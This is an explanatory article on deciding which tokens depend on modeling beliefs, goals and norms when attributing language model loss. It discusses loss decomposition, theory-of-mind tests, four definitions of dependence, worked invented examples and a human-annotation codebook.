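# How to decide which tokens depend on modeling a mind when attributing language model loss

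## What per-token loss is and what a share of it would show

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large body of human writing, adjusting the network wherever its predictions are poor. Loss measures how poor they are. Developers usually report it as a single average over millions of words, although each prediction has its own loss. Some researchers claim that a model can lower much of this loss only by modeling the beliefs, goals and norms of the people who wrote the text or who appear in it. Testing that claim requires deciding which points in a text depend on modeling a mind and which depend on syntax, facts or style.

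### Tokens and loss

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer divides it by a fixed scheme into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured an average of 4.79 characters per token on web text.

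At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that the writer used:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

Per-token loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, a token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats (one bit), and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9 nats. Cross-entropy loss, which training lowers, is the average of these per-token losses.

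Suppose that in a story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to a shelf. The next sentence is "Anna came back and looked in the drawer." The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| came | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| back | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| looked | 0.05 | 3.00 |
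| in | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| drawer | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The sentence has a total loss of 11.15 nats, or 1.24 per token, and "looked" accounts for 27 percent of it. The loss on "drawer" is only 0.69 nats, but this is the token where it matters that Anna never saw the keys move. A predictor that used only the keys' actual location would favor "shelf" and might give "drawer” a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.00 nats. Mental-state modeling means using an estimate of someone's beliefs, goals or accepted norms to predict what comes next. If the model avoids the higher loss this way, the effect of the modeling is the loss it removed, which is not part of the total. But a tendency to repeat a noun from earlier in the passage could also produce the loss of 0.69.

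### Remaining, removed and irreducible loss

The table shows the trained model's remaining loss. Removed loss is the difference between that and a cruder predictor's loss. A uniform guess over OLMo's vocabulary gives a loss of 11.5 nats at every token. A predictor that uses only token frequencies does far better, though *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that this predictor's uncertainty can still exceed that of an ideal predictor with full context by several bits per token. The amount removed therefore depends on the baseline predictor, and a share can refer to any of several totals.

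Some of the remaining loss would survive any improvement, because a writer has real choices about how to go on. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the split exactly. Let p be the true distribution of next tokens in a given context and q the model's distribution. Averaged over contexts,

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the expected loss of a predictor with correct probabilities. KL(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match, and it is the only part of the loss that a better model can reduce.

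Nobody observes p, so researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of models of many sizes and extending it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte on web text from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They call this uncertainty their most important limitation. At 4.79 characters per token, their estimate is very roughly 1.5 nats per token.

The estimated floor depends a good deal on how the equation is fitted. The 2022 scaling study that produced the Chinchilla model implied a floor of 1.6934 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure, refitted the same equation and got 1.8172. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and about 20 training tokens for each. With those values, the original equation leaves about 0.23 nats per token above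 the floor and the refitted one about 0.16. The refitted floor is 7 percent higher, but the estimated room for improvement is almost a third smaller. By either equation, roughly nine-tenths of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible.

The choice of equation can matter even more than the fit. For program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares one scaling equation that implies a substantial floor with another that implies a floor near zero. The floor also depends on how much context the model has. When Scheibner and colleagues gave models longer stretches of web text, the average loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Uncertainty that is irreducible after one sentence may be reducible after several pages, because the model has more information about the subject and the writer.

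None of this divides the loss on a single token into entropy and a reducible part. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that this division requires asking humans. They use the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence is certain of the answer, so its entropy is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. Without the human's certainty, we couldn't rule out that the same loss came from real ambiguity in the sentence. Answering correctly takes both knowledge of demonstrations and some idea of what councilmen want to avoid, so the loss has more than one cause even in this simple case.

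### The argument that prediction requires modeling writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes text as the product of people whose beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something. A training corpus contains only the text, but one writer's beliefs constrain a whole document, so a predictor that infers them from the opening lines will do better on the lines that follow. For example, if a sentence begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are", grammar and ordinary knowledge are enough to make a prediction about the next word. If that word turns out to be "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else a person who believes rutabagas are sentient would believe.

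He concludes from this that current models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of the people in the text, and that these representations causally affect what the models predict.

Andreas's demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia. Some authors believe a set of statements A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both. Each article has one author and doesn't state the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each. A simple classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

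Andreas reports no loss figures for this, but we can calculate them for a simplified version. Suppose A and B are equally large and have nothing in common, and authors pick statements at random. A predictor given the author's type would save 0.46 nats per statement compared with one that ignores authorship. A predictor that has to infer the type would save about 0.35, because it is uncertain of the type at first. That saving is 8 percent of the loss of the predictor that ignores authorship if there are 100 possible statements, and 15 percent if there are ten. The share changes because the amount of other uncertainty changes, while the modeling of the author stays the same.

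The evidence from natural text is more limited. Andreas describes a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in which a single internal unit tracked whether a review was favorable, matching ratings with 92 percent accuracy. The unit could be tracking the writer's attitude or just the tone of the words so far. He also cites a test built around common misconceptions, where a prompt describing a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38 to 58 percent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20 percent. He concedes that these examples cover only narrow aspects of belief and desire, all in English, and that real corpora include text that machines generated or that nobody wrote with any particular intention. His argument gives good reason to think that some tokens depend on modeling a writer, but no basis for estimating how many do or how much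 loss they carry.

### The case for surface regularities

The opposing view is that simple statistics may explain most of the variation in per-token loss. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the log-probabilities that models assign to words from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its probability given the four preceding words (a 5-gram probability), and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence. They tested over 110,000 words on more than 1,400 snapshots of models at different stages of training. Early in training, the three measures explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. That share then dropped, but it never fell below half, even for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters.

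That result seriously challenges the view that modeling minds matters throughout the loss, but explained variance is not a share of loss. Variance concerns how log-probabilities differ from word to word, so if the loss on every word rose by one nat, the explained variance would stay the same. The test material also favors the surface measures. Michaelov and colleagues took words from single sentences with no capitalized word after the first. This leaves out most names and all earlier paragraphs, which are most of the context in which keeping track of a person would help prediction.

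Other work on short word sequences supports the same conclusion, with a similar qualification. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) shows that rules built from counts of such sequences often approximate a model's predictions well. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the best rule for each token matches the model's top choice up to 68 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and how the rule is chosen. But *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with 5-gram scores falls from 0.57 in a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion. Michaelov and colleagues also found that the fit dropped most in their largest models. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the surface account probably fits current ones less well.

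### How loss spreads over tokens

Counting tokens will not settle this question, because tokens contribute very unequally to the average loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on each of about 10 million test tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection. They tested several models in the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers. Losses near zero were by far the most common, especially in larger models, but added little to the mean. Tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on the model's size, dominated it. A loss of 5 bits means that the model gave the right token a probability of 1 in 32, and 10 bits means about 1 in 1,000.

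A token with a loss of 7 bits adds as much to the total as seventy tokens with a loss of 0.1 bits each. Take 1,000 tokens with invented losses: 600 at 0.1 bits, 250 at 2 bits and 150 at 7 bits. The total is 1,610 bits, and the 15 percent of tokens at 7 bits supply 65 percent of it. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 tokens depend on modeling a mind. They account for 13 percent of the model's remaining loss if all 30 are among the 7-bit tokens, but only 0.2 percent if all 30 are among the 0.1-bit tokens, perhaps because the model already predicts them well.

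More recent models show a wide spread too. For Llama-3.1-8B on web text, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports that the entropy of the model's prediction exceeds 5 in a non-negligible number of contexts. Even if that figure is in bits rather than nats, the model is more uncertain there than it would be among 32 equally likely tokens. In OLMo 2 1B, Scheibner and colleagues found that as context gets longer, more tokens become almost perfectly predictable, while the uncertainty of the rest declines slowly.

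High loss on a token does not by itself show that predicting it depends on modeling a mind. An unfamiliar surname or the last digits of a price may have high loss because nothing earlier in the text determines them. At least some of the loss on hard tokens is reducible, however. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared Pythia models that differ only in their random starting point and found that the models' disagreement shrinks more slowly with size on hard tokens than on easy ones. Pooling the models' predictions turns that disagreement into lower loss. The loss on a single token also often has several causes. Michaud and colleagues, testing a hypothesis that models learn discrete skills, found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in a single drop.

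### Whether anyone has measured the share

A share of loss is the fraction of a stated total that an analyst attributes to modeling mental states. It would show how much of the improvement in prediction on a given body of text comes from modeling people. A small share would not show that models lack this ability. Arora and Goyal note that a tiny fall in average loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do, because most of the average is the entropy of the language.

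A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no published measurement of this share. The search did not cover the wider web, news or forums, so a figure may exist there. Among the nearest results, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on false-belief tasks, which are stories like the one about Anna's keys, rises with model size in the OLMo 2 family. Those stories are written for the test, so accuracy on them does not show how often such problems occur in ordinary text.

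*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) computes a contribution to loss in an artificial setting. A hidden variable determines whether a statement gives the correct answer or a random one, and a formula compares the best possible loss with and without access to that variable. With 100 possible answers and the variable set to "correct" half the time, access lowers the loss from 2.97 nats to 2.30, or by 22 percent. The calculation works because the experimenter defined the variable and knows its value for every statement. Ordinary text isn't labeled with the writer's beliefs, so an analyst has to define the label before measuring its contribution to loss.

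## Deciding what counts as depending on a mind

Whether a token gets the label should depend on whether modeling what someone thinks helps predict it. The easiest mistake is to label every token that mentions a mind. In "It is widely believed that the bridge is Roman", "believed" names a mental state, but the words "It is widely" make it likely regardless of what anyone thinks about bridges. In "She went to get the letter and opened the drawer", no word names a belief, but if someone has moved the letter from the drawer to a safe without telling her, "drawer" is a good guess because she thinks the letter is still there. Searching for mental verbs would mislabel both tokens.

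Mental verbs also affect how models predict the words that follow. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The last sentence began either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". On average, "thinks" pushed the models toward the original location, an effect separate from whether John had seen the move. People showed the same bias, with a size near the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that the cause may be lexical. Writers often use "X thinks P" when P is doubtful or false, so a model could learn from word statistics to associate the verb with error.

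A mental verb can lead a model to the wrong answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports that, late in their initial training, the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters beat chance on false-belief passages only when the last sentence contained a verb like "thinks". Without it, they did worse than chance, although later training improved the larger model. But "thinks" also led the larger model to favor the old location when the last sentence was about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. A mental verb lowering the loss on the next noun therefore isn't enough to label that noun mind-dependent.

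### Whose mind and which mental state

An analyst also has to record whose mind a token depends on, because a passage may involve several people. The table gives an invented example for each of four cases, along with another cause that could make the same token likely.

| Whose mind | Example | Token | Mental cause | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's | A restaurant review lists three complaints and ends "I won't be back" | back | The author's opinion of the restaurant | The negative tone of earlier words |
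| A character's | "She went to get the letter and opened the drawer" | drawer | Where she thinks the letter is | Repetition of an earlier noun |
| The addressee's | A beginner's manual has "RAM, or random-access memory" | or | The writer's guess that readers don't know the abbreviation | The usual style of manuals |
| A community's | "I'm sorry for your loss" | loss | A norm about speaking to the bereaved | A fixed phrase |

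Andreas gives examples of the author and character cases from a version of GPT-3, an early large language model. In one sample, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them. Each sentence is grammatical, but no author with consistent beliefs would write both. In another, a character, Pat, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate when the prompt described Pat as a physicist, but expected the bowling ball to land first when the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration. The physics is the same in both versions, so the difference reflects what each Pat would probably believe.

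Andreas distinguishes beliefs, which are informative about what someone has observed, from desires, which are informative about what someone does but not about what they have observed. A norm is a rule that people in a group expect one another to follow, so evidence about it can come from anyone in the group. Many tokens depend on more than one of these. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues that beliefs and desires can explain behavior only in combination. If the woman in the example wanted to avoid the letter, the same false belief would give her a reason to leave the drawer shut. "Drawer" therefore needs labels for both her goal and her belief.

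Beliefs are easy to confuse with facts because most everyday beliefs are true, so a predictor that tracks only facts will usually do as well as one that also tracks beliefs. Tracking beliefs matters when someone is mistaken or uninformed, or when people disagree.

Norms are hard to separate from style. British writers put a "u" in "colour", and an editor may correct those who don't, so the spelling is loosely a norm. But a model needs only the spellings earlier in the document to predict it. A workable rule is to count only norms about how people should act and speak to one another, and to label spelling, punctuation and layout as style. Even a norm of conduct may require little modeling of any individual. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind Your Theory* that people who are cooperating can often rely on shared norms and reason little about one another's minds. It therefore makes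 sense to put norm tokens in a separate category, so that an analyst can compute the share of loss that depends on modeling a mind with and without them.

A character's goal and a genre formula can predict the same words. Near the end of a detective novel, the detective calls the suspects together. He wants to expose the murderer, but the scene is so common that a predictor could expect it without tracking what he wants. One check is to keep the genre and change the goal, for example by having the detective protect the murderer. If the same words remain likely, the formula is probably enough to predict them.

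### Four definitions of dependence

Even when the mind and the state are clear, "depends" can mean at least four things, and they don't always give the same label.

Under one definition, a token depends on a mind if the best explanation of why the writer used it cites a mental state. Meeting this definition would show something about how the text came about, but nothing about how a model predicts it. On Andreas's account, writers produce text to carry out their intentions, so every "the" and "of" would also qualify. We can avoid this by requiring a mental state to explain why the writer used this word instead of the most likely alternative. For "drawer", the alternative is "safe", and the character's belief explains the choice.

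A character's belief can explain an action without being needed to predict it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a story in which Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom after Anne leaves. Anne's false belief explains why she later looks in the kitchen, but a model could predict "kitchen" simply because forks are usually there. If so, removing every sign that Anne missed the move would hardly change the loss on that word.

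Under a second definition, based on evidence, a token depends on a mind if its loss rises when an analyst removes the parts of the context that indicate the mental state. The context gain is the loss without those parts minus the loss with them. A positive gain would establish that the context contains useful information about the state and that the model uses it, but not that the model represents a belief. Bennett, in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, suggests that an animal hiding from another may understand only lines of sight and have no thoughts about the other's mind. Similarly, a model might have a rule that people search for an object in the last place it was in their view. Removing the signs of a character's absence would raise this model's loss, even though the model has no separate representation of her belief to disable.

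Which tokens count as mind-dependent also depends on which evidence the analyst removes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares beliefs that the text states with beliefs that a reader must infer from what a character saw. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, changing which event the character saw changed the predicted belief in 99 percent of the inferred cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a clause about what the character saw did not change the prediction. An analyst who removed only information about what characters see would therefore label the inferred beliefs mind-dependent but not the stated ones.

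Under a third definition, a token depends on a mind if ablating (disabling) the model's representation of the mental state raises the loss on that token. This would show that a particular model uses that representation for that token. The definition could include stated beliefs that the test of what characters see leaves out. When Steele and colleagues disabled a component that selects the character's belief over the facts, one model's correct answers about stated beliefs fell from 96 percent to zero. But a model too weak to track beliefs has no such component, so "drawer" would not be mind-dependent for that model even though a belief explains the word.

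The analyst also has to find the right component. Steele and colleagues identified another part of the model that holds the believed value, such as the believed color of a cup. Changing that part altered answers about the cup's actual color nearly as strongly as answers about the belief, so disabling it could make ordinary factual words look mind-dependent.

The fourth and most demanding definition is necessity: tokens depend on a mind if no predictor of a given size could predict them as well without representing the mental state. This would be a fact about the text, and would hold even for predictors that nobody has built. Because even a small predictor can memorize one word, the definition has to apply to a large collection of passages rather than a single token. It could include false-belief tokens that every current model predicts badly, where removing evidence or disabling a component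 would have no effect. It could also exclude a stock phrase that a model happens to predict from someone's intention. Disabling the model's representation of that intention would raise its loss, but a predictor that uses simple phrase counts might do just as well.

### One passage under the four definitions

The following invented passage contains five words that show where the definitions agree and disagree.

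> Clara put her neighbour's letter in the drawer and took the train to Edinburgh, the capital of Scotland. While she was away, Tom moved the letter to a safe the colour of rust. When she got back, he invited her to lunch. "I'm afraid I can't," she said. "I have a letter to answer." She went to get the letter and opened the drawer.

The table treats each word as one token. "Of" means the one before "Scotland", and "drawer" means the last word. The answers are expectations rather than measurements, and those in the ablation column assume a model that can track beliefs.

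| Token | A mental state explains it | Removing evidence raises loss | Disabling the representation raises loss | Necessary at a given size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | No | No | No | No |
| Scotland | No | No | No | No |
| colour | Only if spelling counts as a norm | Only if spelling counts as a norm | Only if the model represents the writer's norms | No |
| can't | Yes | Barely | Possibly | No |
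| drawer | Yes | Yes, if all the evidence goes | Yes | Not for one passage, but perhaps for a large and varied set |

A model can predict "of" from grammar and "Scotland" from geography. The author presumably believes that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, but the belief is true, so tracking it separately from the fact doesn't improve the prediction.

"Colour" can have a large context gain without depending on a belief or a goal. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.27 in the passage as written and 0.12 if "friend's" replaces "neighbour's". The loss rises from 1.31 to 2.12 nats, so the context gain is 0.81 nats. "Neighbour's" is mainly evidence of how the author spells. If spelling counts as style, this gain doesn't belong in the share.

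Clara says "can't" because her goal is to decline the invitation to lunch. She says "I'm afraid" because of a norm against blunt refusals, not because she is frightened. But "I'm afraid I" already makes "can't" very likely, so removing the invitation would have little effect on the loss on "can't".

For "drawer", suppose the probability is 0.60 in the original passage and 0.30 after an analyst removes all three signs that Clara missed the move: the train journey, "While she was away" and "When she got back". The loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20 nats, so the gain is 0.69. Removing only one sign might leave the loss almost unchanged and make the token look independent of her belief. The remaining probability of 0.30 could come from repetition of the noun, or from the fact that people often keep letters in drawers. So only part of the model's success on this word depends on Clara's belief, and in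 these invented figures the gain is smaller than for "colour".

### Whether a statistical explanation is enough

A skeptic can give a statistical explanation for any of these words. For "drawer", the model may have learned from many stories that people who were absent look in the old place. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the general form of this objection, which is that when a nonmental explanation is available, the mental one is superfluous because it assumes more than necessary.

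Researchers who study animals have long had the same argument about chimpanzees. *Snipping or Editing* sets out two hypotheses from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In the first, a subordinate chimpanzee observes a dominant one's behavior, forms a belief about the dominant one's mind, and acts on that belief. In the second, the subordinate goes directly from the observed behavior to its own action. The second is called simpler because it leaves out a step. A model could likewise go from Clara's absence to "drawer" without estimating her belief. Philosophers have imagined a demon that has no grasp of mental states but predicts behavior as well as any mindreader. The demon shows that good prediction never proves mindreading, but it gives no reason to think that any actual animal or model works that way.

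One reply is that a mental and a statistical explanation can both be true. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Redescription Fallacy" to infer that a system can't model a mental capacity because we can describe its operations in simpler terms. We can describe a piano as hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. *Deflating Deflationism* adds that some next-token predictions are also reasoning problems, such as finishing a syllogism about whether Socrates is mortal. These replies answer the claim that a statistical process could never model a mind, but they don't show that a given model does. A model could finish the Socrates syllogism from memory, for example.

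Halina's argument in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015) is more useful for labeling. She holds that an alternative explanation doesn't gain support from the data merely by being available. For a token, the skeptic therefore has to propose a specific shortcut and work out what else it predicts. For example, if the model simply repeats the first container in the story, "drawer" should stay just as likely when Clara watches Tom move the letter, which an analyst can test. The claim that the model uses "just statistics" makes no prediction about that case.

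The statistical explanation also has to fit into a predictor of limited size. Suppose stories can indicate where Clara thinks the letter is in ten ways, such as showing her put it there or read a note about it, and her belief can affect the text in ten ways, such as where she looks, what she says and what surprises her. A predictor that connects each kind of evidence directly to each effect needs 100 rules. If it first computes one variable, the place where Clara expects the letter to be, it needs ten rules to set the variable and ten to use it.

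That variable functions much like a belief. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that beliefs are real because they allow short descriptions that predict what people do. Dennett compares them to centers of gravity, which he considers real because they are good abstract objects. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* mentions a related criterion from the psychologist Andrew Whiten, who counts an animal as representing an underlying variable when it can link situations that look sufficiently different.

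This argument makes a shared variable plausible but doesn't show that any particular model has one. A model with billions of parameters has room for 100 rules, so lack of space would rule out shortcuts only if the model had to handle a much greater variety of situations. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* describes a technique for building the smallest model that keeps all the predictive power a signal allows, but training a language model doesn't guarantee that result. Clatterbuck, writing about causal models of mindreading, points out that comparing models by fit and complexity can show the advantages of an intermediate variable but doesn't provide a way to test for one.

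When we attribute loss, we can count using the variable as mental-state modeling if it combines what Clara has seen with what others have told her, and then affects predictions of her actions, words and surprise. We don't have to settle whether the variable is truly a belief. A rule that works only for sentences about searching is a shortcut and doesn't count as mental-state modeling.

### What theory-of-mind tests measure

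Psychologists call the ability to reason about mental states theory of mind, and researchers disagree about whether language models have it. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement arises because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. These questions can have different answers, since a lookup table can solve multiplication problems correctly without multiplying. Hu and colleagues find that most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most claims that they lack it concern the computation. A token can count as mind-dependent on one test and not the other without contradiction, because removing evidence tests a model's answers and ablation tests its computation.

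Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. In one test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character called Sam reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When the story made the bag transparent, models that had succeeded before still predicted that she would expect chocolate, even though she could now see the popcorn. This suggests they were following a shallow rule about labels, but Hu and colleagues note that a model might instead fail because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing. They also note that people do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models. For the same reason, high loss on a token doesn't show that the model failed to track the character's mind.

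Wagner and colleagues object that most tests skip the first step, which is recognizing that a situation calls for reasoning about someone's beliefs, because the questions usually make this obvious. When they asked models how many levels of belief a question involved, GPT-4o was nearly perfect. In ordinary text, the need is rarely so clear. Wagner and colleagues also argue that a correct answer is evidence of theory of mind only if the problem requires it, and even then the model may have used an accidental correlation. Low loss on "drawer" is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind until we know how well a predictor would do without the information about Clara's belief.

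Of these definitions, removing evidence is the most practical main one for a share of loss, because it gives an amount in nats for each token and doesn't require a theory of the model's internals. People can apply the explanation definition by reading, so they can use it to choose which tokens to test. An edit that removes evidence about a mind may also remove information about style or topic, so each edit needs a matched control, a similar change that leaves every mental state the same. Where a model's internals are available, ablation can help show whether the remaining gain comes from tracking a mind or from a narrower rule. The necessity definition suits claims about a whole body of text, but it requires a proof about all predictors of a given size, which testing existing models can't provide.

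## Labeling tokens with human annotators

To use the explanation definition to choose tokens for testing, an analyst samples tokens, fixes the context that annotators see, asks them to guess each token before revealing it, and then asks which information they needed.

### Sampling tokens and fixing the context

Uniform sampling gives every token the same chance of selection. It is the natural way to estimate how common mind-dependent tokens are, but annotators spend most of their time on tokens with almost no loss. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 tokens, 600 had a loss of 0.1 bits, 250 had 2 bits and 150 had 7 bits. A uniform sample of 100 would include about 60 of the 0.1-bit tokens, which supply only about 4 percent of the loss.

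Sampling in proportion to loss would instead select about 4 tokens at 0.1 bits, 31 at 2 bits and 65 at 7 bits. The fraction of this sample that annotators label mind-dependent estimates the share of the remaining loss that falls on such tokens. But if a model predicts "drawer" well because it tracks Clara's belief, little loss remains on that word and the sample will rarely include it. To study improvement over a baseline, an analyst should therefore sample in proportion to the baseline's loss. Recording each token's chance of selection lets the analyst reweight the labels later to estimate a different total.

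If 50 of 1,000 uniformly sampled tokens get the label, the estimate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.4 percent. This interval is valid only if the tokens are independent. Tokens from the same story are not, so it is better to sample a few tokens from each of many documents.

Another way to find rare cases is to have a program look for them first. *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a large dataset about whether texts present events as real, used this method for its training data. Annotators checked only the events that the program had labeled as something other than certainly real. Doing the same for mind-dependent tokens would save a lot of work, but annotators would never see the ones that the program missed, so at least part of the sample should be random.

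Annotators should see the text that the model has before the token and nothing after it. If that text is too long for a person to read, the analyst can cut it to a few hundred words and recompute the model's loss with the same cut. Annotators should be allowed to use general knowledge, since the model has it too. By contrast, *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) tells annotators to judge each event from its own sentence and to ignore the surrounding text and what they know about the world. Under this rule, an annotator could not give "drawer" a belief label in "She went to get the letter and opened the drawer", because the sentence contains no sign that she is mistaken.

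Annotators should guess whole words, because parts of words mean little to them. The loss on a word is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the analyst can apply the word's label to that sum.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

For each word, the annotator writes up to three guesses, gives a confidence for each, and notes what in the text led to the guesses. The analyst then reveals the word and asks the annotator what made it more likely than the best alternative. The annotator highlights that information in the text, or marks the word "unpredictable" if nothing points to it. *MAVEN-Fact* similarly required annotators to extract the supporting words for its rarer labels. For mind-dependent tokens, an analyst can also use the highlighted words to decide what to edit in a later test.

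The order matters because people who already know the answer can easily explain it by a motive. Suppose the sentence is "He put down his coffee and picked up the phone", and nothing earlier suggests he has a call to make. An annotator who sees "phone" first may say that he wanted to call someone. An annotator who has to guess might write "newspaper", "phone" and "cup", all with low confidence, and would have no reason to mention a call. The first annotator inferred the goal from the word, which a predictor would not have seen yet. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it.

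People may also favor intentional explanations in general, though the evidence is mixed. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, had people read sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire". Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions intentional, and Rosset concluded that adults have an implicit bias toward inferring intention. Hughes, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found no effect of time pressure, and their participants responded faster to unintentional actions than to intentional ones.

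Neither experiment asked people to explain words in a text, so an annotation project should measure the bias in its own task. It can show half the annotators the word at the start, have the other half guess it first, and compare how often each group chooses a belief or a goal as the explanation. Guessing first doesn't remove the bias completely, because annotators still choose their final labels after seeing the word. A mental label is more credible if the annotator mentioned the mental state when guessing.

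### A short codebook

A codebook is the set of rules that annotators follow. The one below has six labels, and the example word is in bold.

| Label | Use it if | Do not use it if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The best guess would change if the person knew or believed something else | Only the word itself shows the belief | Clara, who missed the move, opened the **drawer** |
| Goal | The best guess would change if the person wanted something else | Only the word itself shows the goal | Tom wanted nobody to read the letter, so he **burned** it |
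| Norm | A rule about how people should treat or speak to one another makes the word likely | The rule is about spelling, punctuation or layout | She stepped on his foot and said **sorry** |
| Syntax | Grammar or a fixed phrase makes the word likely | Grammar predicts only the kind of word | as well **as** |
| Fact | General knowledge or something earlier in the text makes the word likely, whoever knows it | The information matters only because someone believes it | Edinburgh, the capital of **Scotland** |
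| Style | The writer's spelling, tone, format or genre makes the word likely | The word depends on the writer's opinion of the subject | **colour**, after "neighbour" |

Annotators check every rule for each word, because several may apply. For "drawer", they imagine that Clara had watched Tom move the letter. The best guess would then be "safe", so "drawer" gets the belief label. A different goal would also change the guess, so it gets the goal label. It gets the fact label too, because people often keep letters in drawers and the passage has already mentioned a drawer.

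When annotators label a token as mental, they also record whose mind is involved. They need a special rule for authors, who presumably believe most of what they write. An author's belief counts only if earlier text gives evidence of it and that evidence changes the best guess at the token.

The imagined changes, like a set of tests in Saurí's guidelines, give every annotator the same thing to try, so they don't have to rely only on a general impression. To decide whether a writer presents an event as probable or leaves it open, Saurí's annotators try adding a sentence that contradicts it. A writer can follow "Iraq has agreed to allow Soviets in Kuwait to leave" by saying that most of them decided to stay, but the same addition sounds wrong after "Soviets in Kuwait will most probably leave". An analyst can also derive categories from the words whose predictions change most with context, but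 would still have to decide which categories involve minds.

### One label, several labels or points

Annotators can record the causes of a mixed token by choosing one category, choosing every category that applies, or dividing 100 points among the categories. The invented figures below show how much the format can affect the result.

| Word | Loss (nats) | One category | Several categories | Points for mental causes |
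|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 0.10 | Fact | Fact | 0 |
| can't | 0.30 | Syntax | Syntax, goal | 30 |
| drawer | 0.51 | Belief | Belief, goal, fact | 60 |
| **Mental share of loss** | | **56%** | **89%** | **44%** |

The share for several categories counts the whole loss of any word with at least one mental label. The words and the model are the same in every column, but the share in one column is twice that in another.

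A single category is quick to choose and makes annotators easy to compare. But two annotators who agree that "drawer" depends on both a belief and a fact may break the tie differently, so their labels will differ even though they agree. Letting annotators choose several categories avoids this but doesn't record how much each cause matters. If an analyst then adds the full 0.51 nats of loss on "drawer" to each of belief, goal and fact, the total becomes 1.53 nats.

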